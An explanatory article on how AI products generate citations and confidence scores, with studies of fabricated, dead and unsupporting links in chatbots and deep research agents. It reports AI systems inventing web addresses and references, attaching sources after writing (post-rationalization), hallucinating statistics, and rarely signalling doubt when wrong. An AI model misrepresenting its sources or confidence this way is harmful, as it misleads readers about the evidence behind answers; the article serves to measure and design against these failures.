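# Citations, source links and confidence scores in AI products: when they lack substance, how to test them and how to design them

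## What do citations and confidence scores in an AI answer promise?

AI products often attach signals of reliability to their prose answers, mainly citations and statements of confidence. A citation links a sentence in the answer to a source, usually through a numbered link. A stated confidence is a figure or phrase that a language model generates to indicate how likely its answer is to be right, such as "95% confident" or "I think". In human writing, a footnote usually means that the author looked something up, and a percentage usually means that somebody had grounds for the number. Readers expect the same of AI answers, but whether those expectations hold depends on how the system produced the answer, which readers cannot see on the screen.

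### How an AI system produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. To answer a question, it computes probabilities for the possible next words (strictly, short pieces of words), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, which come to hold a good deal of factual information because information about Berlin, for example, helps the model predict text about Berlin. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. It doesn't include a record of where each fact came from. A model working from its parameters alone can still output an author, a title and a web address, because its training text contained many of them, but it generates them piece by piece like any other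 text.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model to use in writing its answer. Cloudflare's developer guide *Show source citations in responses* describes a system that finds matching passages in a collection of documents, sends them to the model with the question, and returns the answer together with the passages. This gives the model something to cite but does not ensure that it cites the passages properly, or at all. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that standard RAG has no built-in way of producing references, so developers must add one.

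Chatbots with web search work on the same principle but leave more decisions to the model. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. The model decides whether to search, writes one or more queries, and then combines the search results with what it learned in training. An answer full of links may therefore contain sentences that aren't based on any of the linked pages.

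A deep research agent runs many searches by itself and writes a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) contrasts such agents with search-augmented models, which handle a single query with search built in. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended product as an answer in which every citation leads with one click to a source that supports the statement.

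### What the user sees

The most common form of citation is an in-line marker placed directly after a claim. Other products list references separately, quote the source word for word, or highlight the parts of a source that influenced the answer. Many combine several forms. In ChatGPT, a user can click an in-line citation to open the source, or point at it on a desktop computer for a preview. ChatGPT also has a Sources button, which opens a list of cited sources and "other relevant links", according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says the links behind a similar button in its Gemini chatbot "may include content that is related to parts of Gemini's response", so a linked page may not be where the answer came from.

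Google's search engine also shows AI-generated answers, with links displayed as cards. In February 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that groups of links had begun to pop up when desktop users hover over them. In May, Budaraju (2026), a Google vice president, announced more links right beside the relevant text in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. In one example, an answer about cycling the Californian coast has a link to a touring guide next to the bullet point on terrain. Budaraju presents these links as a way to "dig deeper" into useful websites. They are offered as further reading, but on the screen they look much like evidence. Readers who take every adjacent link as proof of the sentence expect more than Google has promised.

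AI answers also express confidence in several ways, the least conspicuous being hedging words. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, recommends using conversational phrases such as "I believe" and "It might be", and avoiding percentages unless a user or developer requests them (OpenAI, 2025). If the models follow this guidance, most people who see a percentage in ChatGPT have asked for one.

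Business software shows scores and labels more freely, but "confidence" often has a narrower meaning there than a reader would guess. Microsoft's *Confidence score* describes a service that answers questions by matching them against a stored collection. The service gives each answer a number from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the question, and Microsoft labels part of the upper range "High confidence". An outdated answer still gets a top score if it matches the question perfectly. Amazon's search service Kendra uses labels from "VERY_HIGH" to "LOW", which AWS's *ScoreAttributes* defines as a relative ranking of relevance. Iris, a product that drafts answers for human reviewers, explains its labels on a help page titled *Confidence Scores*. An answer is rated "High" when the customer's own documents address the question and someone has already approved a reply to a very similar one.

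Some numbers next to sources measure contribution rather than confidence. The search company Kagi shows how much each source contributed to an answer, so a 60% share doesn't mean the source is 60% likely to be right. Kagi's *Announcing proportional source attribution in AI answers* describes the longer-term purpose as dividing profits among publishers.

### Five questions about a citation

In an invented example, someone asks an AI product about a local ferry and reads, "The Port Ellery ferry cut its winter crossings by 40% in 2024." A small numbered link after the sentence leads to an article in the Port Ellery Courier, and the label "95% confident" appears below. The link raises five questions, which can have different answers, but the reader will probably take it as a single assurance.

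A citation implies that its source exists, but a fabricated citation refers to a page or work that never existed. The address of an imaginary Courier article can look plausible because newspapers build their web addresses on regular patterns, which language models are good at continuing. Suppose that the Courier did publish the cited article.

A citation implies that the reader can open the source, as they can with the Courier article. A stale link points to a page that once existed but that nobody can now reach. It gives the same error message as a fabricated link, whose page never existed. Rao and colleagues distinguish the two by looking for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy is strong evidence of fabrication but not proof. A link may also lead to a working page behind a paywall, which doesn't help a reader without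 access.

Citation support, which many papers call citation correctness, means that the cited source backs the sentence it is attached to. The article about the ferry dates from October 2023 and has the right figure, but it reports that the operator was considering a 40% cut, so it doesn't support the claim that the cut happened. The claim may still be true, because support depends only on whether the cited source backs it.

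A source can support a sentence even if the system didn't use it to write that sentence. Suppose the link instead leads to the operator's annual report for 2024, which confirms the cut. The model may still have produced the sentence from its parameters, or from a passenger forum among the search results, and then attached the report because it seemed to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the source both supports the sentence and had a causal effect on it. The paper gives the example of a model stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and citing a document that contains exactly that fact. The output is the same whether the model drew on the document or already had the answer, so a reader can't tell from the text which happened. Asking the chatbot is no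 better, since Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

A reader who checks three citations out of thirty and trusts the rest is relying on the process that produced them. For the sentences whose sources the reader has checked and found supportive, that process seems not to matter. But if the system attaches sources after writing the text, finding that one source supports its sentence is weak evidence that the next one does.

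The source must also be reliable for the specific claim. An operator's annual report is a good source for how many crossings the operator ran, but a poor one for whether passengers minded. If the link had led to the forum, where an angry commuter had written that crossings were down 40%, the citation could have passed the other four tests even though the figure was wrong.

### Two questions about a confidence score

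Nobody can test the label "95% confident" on the ferry sentence alone, because 95% is compatible with either outcome, whether or not the ferry cut its crossings by 40%. A test needs many answers that someone has checked for accuracy.

A confidence score is well calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. If a product labels a thousand answers "95% confident" and 950 of them are right, the score is well calibrated. If 700 are right, the score is 25 points too high.

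Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A score can be well calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose a product has given a thousand answers, labelled every one 95%, and got 950 right. The calibration is perfect, but the label doesn't help find the fifty errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has zero calibration error but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. A score can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. If a product gave 99% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, a reader who knew this could use the scores to find every error, but taking "90%" at face value would mean trusting answers that were all wrong.

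Which property matters more depends on the decision. A user choosing which of twenty answers to double-check needs discrimination, while someone deciding whether to book a hotel based on the ferry timetable needs the score itself to be about right. The aim in both cases is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A verbal label such as "High" cannot be well or badly calibrated until somebody has decided what frequency it stands for.

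A good confidence score also doesn't show that the citation beside it supports the claim. In the original version of the example, the Courier article would fail to support the sentence even if the ferry had cut its crossings and 95% were a fair figure for answers of this sort.

### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

These failures can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Writing a footnote has always taken a human author some effort, because the author had to find the work and the passage. People do copy footnotes to works they have not read, but the effort kept some connection between footnotes and research. A language model produces a citation marker as a few more characters of likely text, and can do so just as easily when no source supports the claim. The marker alone is therefore weak evidence that such a source exists.

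The same holds for percentages. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper advocating a different kind of model, argues that a stated confidence is generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. "95%" is an ordinary thing to write after a firm statement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* identifies another cause in how developers test models. The most widely used tests count only right answers, so a lucky guess earns a point, admitting ignorance earns none, and models learn to guess.

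Checking, by contrast, takes a person's time. The reader of the ferry sentence has to open the article, find the passage, notice the word "considering" and form a view of the newspaper. At three minutes a citation, a deep research report with forty citations takes two hours to check, which is a large part of the time the user hoped to save. The companies openly leave this work to the user. OpenAI advises people to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, and Adobe's *Review citations and source content* has much the same instruction for users of its AI Assistant. Design can reduce the time needed. Schreieder and colleagues note that quotations and highlighting take the reader straight to the supporting passage, while an ordinary link leads only to the top of a document. An individual user can do very little to check confidence scores, because testing calibration requires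 hundreds of answers with known outcomes, and in practice only the vendor or a research group will have them.

Researchers face the same checking work on a larger scale, and many of them use an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, for example by deciding whether a source supports a claim. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 such decisions for their audit of AI search products and could not have afforded to pay people for them. They list their reliance on the judge as a limitation, because such judges make mistakes and someone has to compare a sample of their verdicts with human ones.

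## How does an AI answer get its citations, and where can the link to the source break?

Two AI answers may contain the same link even though one model generated the reference from memory and the other wrote its sentence with the page's text in its input. The method largely determines which of the five questions about a citation the system can settle for the reader: whether the source exists, whether it opens, whether it supports the sentence, whether it influenced the sentence, and whether it is reliable. No method settles reliability, because citing a source doesn't make it more reliable.

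### References from memory

In the simplest method, the model generates references from its parameters without searching, and nothing guarantees a good answer to any of the five questions. Wallat and colleagues note that models without retrieval, especially the early versions of ChatGPT, often produced broken links and invented titles and authors.

To produce a web address for the invented ferry story, a model might start with the Port Ellery Courier's domain name, which it could know from training. It might then add "news", "2024" and a run of hyphenated words in the style of a headline, such as "port-ellery-ferry-cuts-winter-crossings". Each piece is likely given the ones before it, but the model never checks whether the Courier has a page at that address. The program that displays the answer usually makes any well-formed address clickable, so the reader sees an ordinary link.

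Adding a search tool doesn't remove this problem by itself. A model given search results can still write a link from memory that isn't among them, unless the surrounding software only allows links to pages the search returned.

### Sources added after the writing

In the generate-then-retrieve method, the model writes the whole answer from its parameters, and the system then searches for pages that seem to support it. The pages exist, since a search engine found them, and most will still open. Whether they support the answer depends on how carefully the system matches pages to sentences. They cannot have influenced the answer, because the model wrote it before the search began. Using a finished claim as the search query also favours pages that repeat the claim, even when the claim is wrong.

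In a variant, the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, and a second, independent search then finds sources to cite. The answer may be based on good documents that the reader never sees. In the ferry example, the model might take the 40% figure from the operator's annual report, and the second search might attach the Courier article, in which the cut was only under consideration. Wallat and colleagues call both methods unfaithful by design. The second search may happen to return the document that the model used, but the method doesn't ensure it.

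Searching afterwards can still be a useful check. If a system deletes or rewrites every sentence it finds no support for, the reader gets a better answer, although the links still don't show where the answer came from.

### Markers written with the answer

A system can also give the model labelled documents and instruct it to write a marker after each statement it takes from one of them. The model then generates the text and citations in a single pass. According to Wallat and colleagues, such a citation may reflect how the model arrived at its statement, but the method does not rule out post-rationalization, which only special tests can detect.

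OpenAI's guide to citation formatting recommends that the model mark a citation with only a short identifier, such as "turn0url1". The first number identifies the call to the search tool, counting from zero, and the second identifies one web address among that call's results. The developer's software finds the identifier in the answer, looks it up among the retrieved items and replaces it with a link. If the model makes up an identifier, the software can drop it because it matches nothing in the list. A made-up web address would be harder to catch because it looks like a real one.

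A system that performs this lookup can guarantee that the search returned the cited page, but not that the model picked the right one. If the model writes "turn0url2" instead of "turn0url1", the reader gets a working link to the wrong article. OpenAI warns that unfamiliar marker formats lead to more citation errors, especially when the model has little room for reasoning or the task is hard. Citing a range of lines takes the reader straight to the evidence, but is harder for the model to get right than citing a whole document. OpenAI recommends citing blocks of text as the default for most systems.

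Google, by contrast, leaves the developer's application to insert the links. According to Google's documentation for Gemini developers, the service returns the answer as plain text, along with a list of sources and a table that matches stretches of the text to them. For example, characters 0 to 85 might go with source 1. Google's sample code works backwards from the end of the answer, because each inserted link shifts the position of all the text after it. An application that gets the positions wrong puts links after the wrong sentences, and one that doesn't insert the links shows the reader no sources in the text. The addresses in the documentation's example redirect through a Google domain, so the reader can't tell from the address which page will open. Google's example of a newer format contains the publisher's own address.

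The model may also cite a page it never read in full. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool describes searching and opening a page as separate actions, and inline citations as links to pages found in the search results. A citation can therefore be based only on the extract that came with the results. Developers can also limit the tool to stored copies of pages, so the live page may have changed or disappeared by the time a reader clicks the link.

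### Interfaces that return the passage

Some interfaces return the supporting passage itself. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one for developers who build on its Claude models. The developer supplies documents and turns on citations. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, which are the smallest units Claude can cite. Claude outputs its citations in a compact internal format, and the service converts each one into the quoted text and its location, which is a page range for a PDF and a character range for plain text. Developers who want different units can divide a document into blocks themselves, and the service uses those blocks unchanged.

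Anthropic states that the feature will cite only documents and locations that the developer provided, so the cited source exists. The feature also largely ensures that readers can see the evidence, because the application can display the quoted passage even when they can't access the full document.

An exact quotation may still not support the claim it is cited for. In the ferry example, the interface could quote exactly the Courier's sentence about considering a 40% cut, but cite it for a claim that the cut took place. The reader would at least see the word "considering" without having to search the article. A quoted sentence can also mislead if the next sentence in the document retracts it. And an exact quotation doesn't show that the passage influenced the answer.

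The interface also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, and it doesn't cite the title and background notes that a developer may attach to a document, although the model sees them. If a developer asks for the answer only as structured data, the response may contain few or no citations. Anthropic advises even developers who use the recommended prompt to check that each extracted value has a citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee one.

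### Through a team of agents

In the methods so far, one model reads the sources and writes the answer. Deep research agents often divide that work among several models, and a claim can lose its source at each handover. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Claude's Research feature as it stood in June 2025. A lead agent plans the work and creates subagents, which search different aspects of the question in parallel. Each subagent sends a summary of its findings to the lead agent, which either orders more research or writes the report. A separate CitationAgent then goes through the report and the documents and decides where citations belong.

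This last step adds sources after the writing, but it draws on documents that the research has already collected, so the cited pages should exist. It also avoids carrying citation markers through several rounds of summarizing. However, the lead agent worked from condensed findings and may never have seen the page that the CitationAgent attaches to its sentence.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) identifies where the link to the source breaks in pipelines of this kind. It covers MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a public deep research leaderboard in May 2026. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the first draft.

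The method compares each sentence with the material the agent received, rather than with the original web pages. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, looks for passages in that material that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination. If they support it only when uncited passages are included, the agent relied on uncited input. If the material had citations and the sentence has none, the agent dropped them. The remaining error is an incomplete citation, where the sources cited in the sentence aren't enough to support it. To trace an error in the final report, the method starts with the orchestrator and works back through the earlier agents until it finds a fault.

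The researchers ran 20 tasks on each system and sampled up to ten sentences per agent and task. The table gives the results for the main agents.

| System | Agent | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher (extracts from one page) | 3.8% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summary of several pages) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
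| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summary of one page) | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summary of one page) | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Agents that condensed a single page made few mistakes, while most of those that combined several sources made many. The orchestrator's large share of the final errors, 84.7% for AI-Q, shows where the last break happened and probably understates the earlier faults. Every sentence of the report passes through the orchestrator, and the tracing, which works backwards, stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the tracing attributes the error only to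 the orchestrator.

The mix of errors differed between systems. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, and the rest were citation faults. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit ran entirely on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, whereas the orchestrators of AI-Q and MS-Agent ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model explains the difference, but they didn't test this by swapping models between systems. Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a source in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's.

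Human annotators labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the automatic method gave the same label for 76% of them. That is good enough to show where a system is weak, but not to judge individual sentences. The annotators didn't check the other two systems.

A false claim can acquire links to real sources as it passes through an AI system. In one AI-Q run, the search tool's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would feed its tracking data into joint databases, which none of the retrieved pages said. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached the addresses that came with the summary. The orchestrator then summarized the researcher's note accurately and kept its links. A reader of the report would have found the claim linked to genuine articles about the office, even though the error arose in the search tool's summary and the later agents accurately passed on what they received.

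In another run, the researcher agent made up a procedure for a Google cloud service, including the commands, and cited the official manual. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about schedules and kept the citation. The vaguer wording made the fabrication harder to notice.

The way a system tracks its sources can also break its citations. MS-Agent's agents cite one another's notes by internal codes, which the system should convert into web addresses before it publishes the report. Some codes remained in the final reports, where they mean nothing to a reader. In AI-Q, the orchestrator can retrieve a list of the addresses and titles found during the run, so it can cite a page after seeing only its title. Hirsch and colleagues later improved AI-Q's citations with small changes to the orchestrator's instructions and inputs.

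### Pages read and pages shown

The links in an answer are usually a selection from the pages that the system consulted. According to OpenAI's web search documentation, inline citations show only the most relevant references, while a separate field, which developers can request, lists every URL consulted. This full list is often longer, but users see it only if the developer displays it. The pages left out of the citations could include one that contradicted the answer.

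Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on a large scale in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*. They used logs from LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. According to *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the site collected these logs in a separate tab, available from 18 March 2025, that offered only models with web search. Within seven weeks, 11,650 people from 136 countries had taken part. Strauss and colleagues analysed 13,929 answers from March and April. The answers came from eleven models in three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini (versions 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Sonar, from the search company Perplexity.

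| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No page visits in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No clickable source in the answer | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Every model could search, but across all of them 15.6% of answers had no logged search and 30% had no clickable source. Some of those answers may not have needed a search. Miroyan and colleagues found that only 19.3% of the prompts they studied asked for a simple fact, while others asked for creative writing or text edits. An answer without a search can still be correct, but it relies on the model's parameters, which a user who chose a search product may not expect.

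The 92% for Gemini probably doesn't describe what users of Google's own apps saw. Strauss and colleagues obtained the answers through Google's interface for developers and counted the references within their text. According to Google's current documentation, that interface delivers the sources separately and leaves it to the application to insert the links. Some links may therefore be missing because of how the logs recorded the sources. Readers would still see no links in any application that doesn't insert them.

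The study's main measure is the attribution gap, the number of relevant pages visited minus the number cited. Because many answers have no gap, Strauss and colleagues estimated the probability that an answer leaves out at least one relevant page and the number it leaves out when it does, then multiplied the two. For a typical current affairs question with five search results, they estimated that Sonar had a 99.3% chance of leaving out at least one page and an expected gap of 3.12 pages. The figures were 70.3% and 3.04 pages for Gemini, and 10.5% and 0.18 pages for GPT-4o.

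Strauss and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's small gap to the log rather than to good practice. OpenAI seems to have recorded little beyond the pages that the answer cited, so the two lists match. They also found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to addresses that weren't in its search log. Either the log was incomplete or the model had written those addresses from memory, and an outsider can't tell which. Gemini, and to a lesser extent Sonar, sometimes produced numbered markers that matched no source. The study left both kinds out of its citation counts.

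A system that opens ten pages and finds five of them useless has no reason to cite those five, so a gap between the pages opened and the pages cited isn't always a fault. Strauss and colleagues assumed that every page in a log was relevant because the provider had already filtered it, but they had no independent check of this. They are mainly concerned about publishers, who lose credit and visitors when an answer uses their pages without citing them. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, is affiliated with a publisher.

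Their comparison of models on identical questions depends less on the absolute size of the gap. The models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each additional page they visited, and this number varied more among each company's own models than between companies. One version of Sonar that used reasoning added 0.44, while a version of Sonar Pro added 0.19. The share of its sources that a system shows therefore seems to be largely a design choice.

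These models are now old, and newer evidence is thin. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports small samples from a company that measures how often brands appear in AI answers. Of 80 real user requests to ChatGPT collected in February 2026, 20 led to an observable search, including 18 of the 23 requests with a commercial purpose but only 2 of the 55 requests for information. In May 2026 the company put 16 questions to GPT-5.3 ten times each with web search available, and four of them never produced a citation. Tannenbaum notes that such answers may still have drawn on a search that the data didn't capture.

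## How often do the cited sources not exist?

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest of the five questions to test, because a program can do most of the checking without reading anything. In April 2026 Rao and colleagues published a large test of this kind. Their program requests each web address much as a browser would. A link is live if the server returns a page, and dead if it returns an error code or doesn't respond in time. A dead link counts as stale if the Wayback Machine has a copy from any date, and as fabricated otherwise.

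The program makes one exception for error code 403, "forbidden", which Rao and colleagues didn't count as a dead link because many academic publishers return it to automated visitors even when the page exists. A link counts as live if any page comes back, so an address invented by a model passes if the newspaper's server responds with its home page.

### Links in chatbot answers and research reports

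Rao and colleagues first used DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Other researchers had already collected answers from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues analysed the answers from ten of those systems. They report 53,090 links in total, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably covers all 23.

| System | Links | Dead links | Fabricated (no archived copy) | Stale (archived copy) |
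|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
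| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two deep research agents had a combined fabrication rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of those eight models. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent working in many steps may blend pieces of the addresses it has retrieved, and that OpenAI may allow its agent to cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't inspect either product to check.

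Their other collection, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 with web search and gathered 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were dead. They don't separate stale links from fabricated ones. They took the links from the search tools' output, not from the finished answers, so some of the dead links may never have reached a reader. A model can hardly invent an address that a search engine has just given it, so the 8.2% mostly measures how out of date the search indexes were.

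The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and individual models varied more between fields. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Rao and colleagues point out that medical pages often move or disappear as guidelines change, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini's rate in the same field was 5.3% and GPT-5.1's was 7.1%.

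Systems that returned more links didn't return better ones. Gemini averaged 10.7 links per question, of which 4.2% were dead. Claude averaged 28.3 with 9.4% dead, and GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 with 8.5% dead. The GPT-5.1 figure counts all Reddit links, which were 18% of its total, as live. Reddit limits rapid automated requests, so Rao and colleagues opened a few of those links by hand and found that they worked. Without Reddit, the rate would be 10.4%. At the same error rate, a longer list contains more bad links. Google's deep research agent averaged 113 links per DRBench report, so a fabrication rate of 13.3% means about 15 fabricated links in each.

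All of these models are old by now, and at least one newer model does far better. *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026) found one failed link among 2,159 from GPT-5.4. The failure rates were much higher for two open models, Llama 4 Maverick (19.2%) and OSS-120B (16.1%). These figures include links that failed for any reason, so they are best compared with the dead links in the table. Checking links before showing them also helps. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

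Ordinary search engines return dead links too. Ahrefs, a company that sells data for search marketing, examined 16 million web addresses in September 2025. According to Ahrefs' *New Study*, 1.01% of the addresses that people clicked in ChatGPT led to pages with an error message in the title, compared with 0.58% for Claude and 0.21% for Gemini. Search Engine Journal gives Google's figure as 0.15%. Of all the addresses ChatGPT mentioned, clicked or not, 2.38% led to error pages, compared with 0.84% of Google's top results. Some dead links are therefore normal for any search product, and only a chatbot's excess over that rate needs another explanation.

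### Is the fabrication rate a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as conservative lower bounds. But a link to a page that once existed counts as fabricated if the Wayback Machine never copied the page, so gaps in the archive can only raise the measured rate. They acknowledge this in a footnote, yet elsewhere they give those gaps as a reason the true rate may be higher.

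Two other studies suggest how large the gaps are. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) identified 824 online research repositories that had gone dead and found archived copies of 680. The test would label links to the other 17% as fabricated, even though those repositories had existed. A single page deep inside a site is probably less likely to have an archived copy than a whole website. *PixelConfig* (2026) searched the archive for the settings files of a tracking tool on live websites and found a recent copy for 68.3% of the trackers on the most popular sites but only 18.1% on health sites. Such files aren't articles, but the difference suggests that the test more often mislabels real links as fabricated when they lead to obscure sites.

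The table allows a rough check of how much this matters. For OpenAI Deep Research, 10.1% of links were dead, and the archive had copies of about two-thirds of those (6.6% of all links). A system that never invented an address would produce these numbers if the archive held about 65% of the pages that have disappeared from the web. For Google's agent, the archive would have to hold only 28% of them, which is harder to believe. None of the roughly 110 dead links from the four GPT models had an archived copy, and no level of archive coverage explains that. Unless something about the form of those addresses prevented a match, the models probably made up most of them.

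Failed requests also cause errors. Rao and colleagues opened 600 links with ambiguous results in a real browser. Of the links that had failed to connect, 52% belonged to working sites, as did 99% of those that had returned a "too many requests" error. The main test counted both kinds as dead, which again pushes the rates up.

The treatment of publishers lowers the measured rates, because a made-up address on a publisher's website gets the same "forbidden" response as a real article, so the test misses it. The browser check couldn't settle these cases either. It was usually blocked in the same way, which proves that the site is running but not that the article exists. Because there are errors in both directions and their size hasn't been measured, the range of 3% to 13% is an estimate, not a minimum.

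### Links to news articles

News articles are a demanding case because many publishers block AI companies' crawlers. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on them in February 2025, and the Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and selected an excerpt from each that led Google to the original within its first three results. They gave each excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. People graded all 1,600 responses.

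The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, which was then in beta. Grok 3 gave 200 citations, and 154 of them led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's responses also had fabricated or broken links, while the other tools had far fewer. Grok sometimes identified the right article but made up its URL. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's home page, an error that an automated test would miss because the link works. The tools also gave little warning that an answer might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

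The researchers ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot this way. Their count of error pages doesn't separate invented addresses from ones that had stopped working, but the originals still appeared in Google searches, so most of these links probably hadn't just stopped working.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer versions of the products. The closest successor is a study of six chatbots, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). In February 2026, researchers asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting, and the best chatbots got about 95% right. The researchers analysed which websites the chatbots cited but not whether the links opened. The underlying paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), reports that the share of answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7% for Gemini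 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, although every model had been told to cite its sources. How often a model cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often but came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited second most often and came fifth.

In a study by public broadcasters, journalists judged over 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. That figure combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it can't show how many of the sources didn't exist.

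Products with web search can still give links from memory when they skip the search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes how, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Two days after the capture, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly.

### References in published papers

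AI systems returned all the links discussed so far. References in published papers are different because human authors chose them, or at least put their names to them. Readers usually can't tell whether a chatbot suggested any of these references, and authors may delete bad suggestions before publishing. The rates for published references therefore don't show how often a product's own links fail.

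*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined both the references that models suggest and the references in published papers. The researchers asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science and checked 331,809 of the results against bibliographic databases and web searches. Half matched no real title. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Switching on web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers used an outside service that may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so the results are best read as a test of the models' memory. Asking a model whether a reference exists did not solve the problem. On 100 references, half of them real, the models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

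Xu and colleagues ran their checking program on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published at eight leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The program flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen assistants then checked by hand over about a month. More than half, 1,301, were real works that the program had failed to match, and another 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and the rest had serious errors in their details. In total, 604 papers (1.07%) contained at least one invalid reference.

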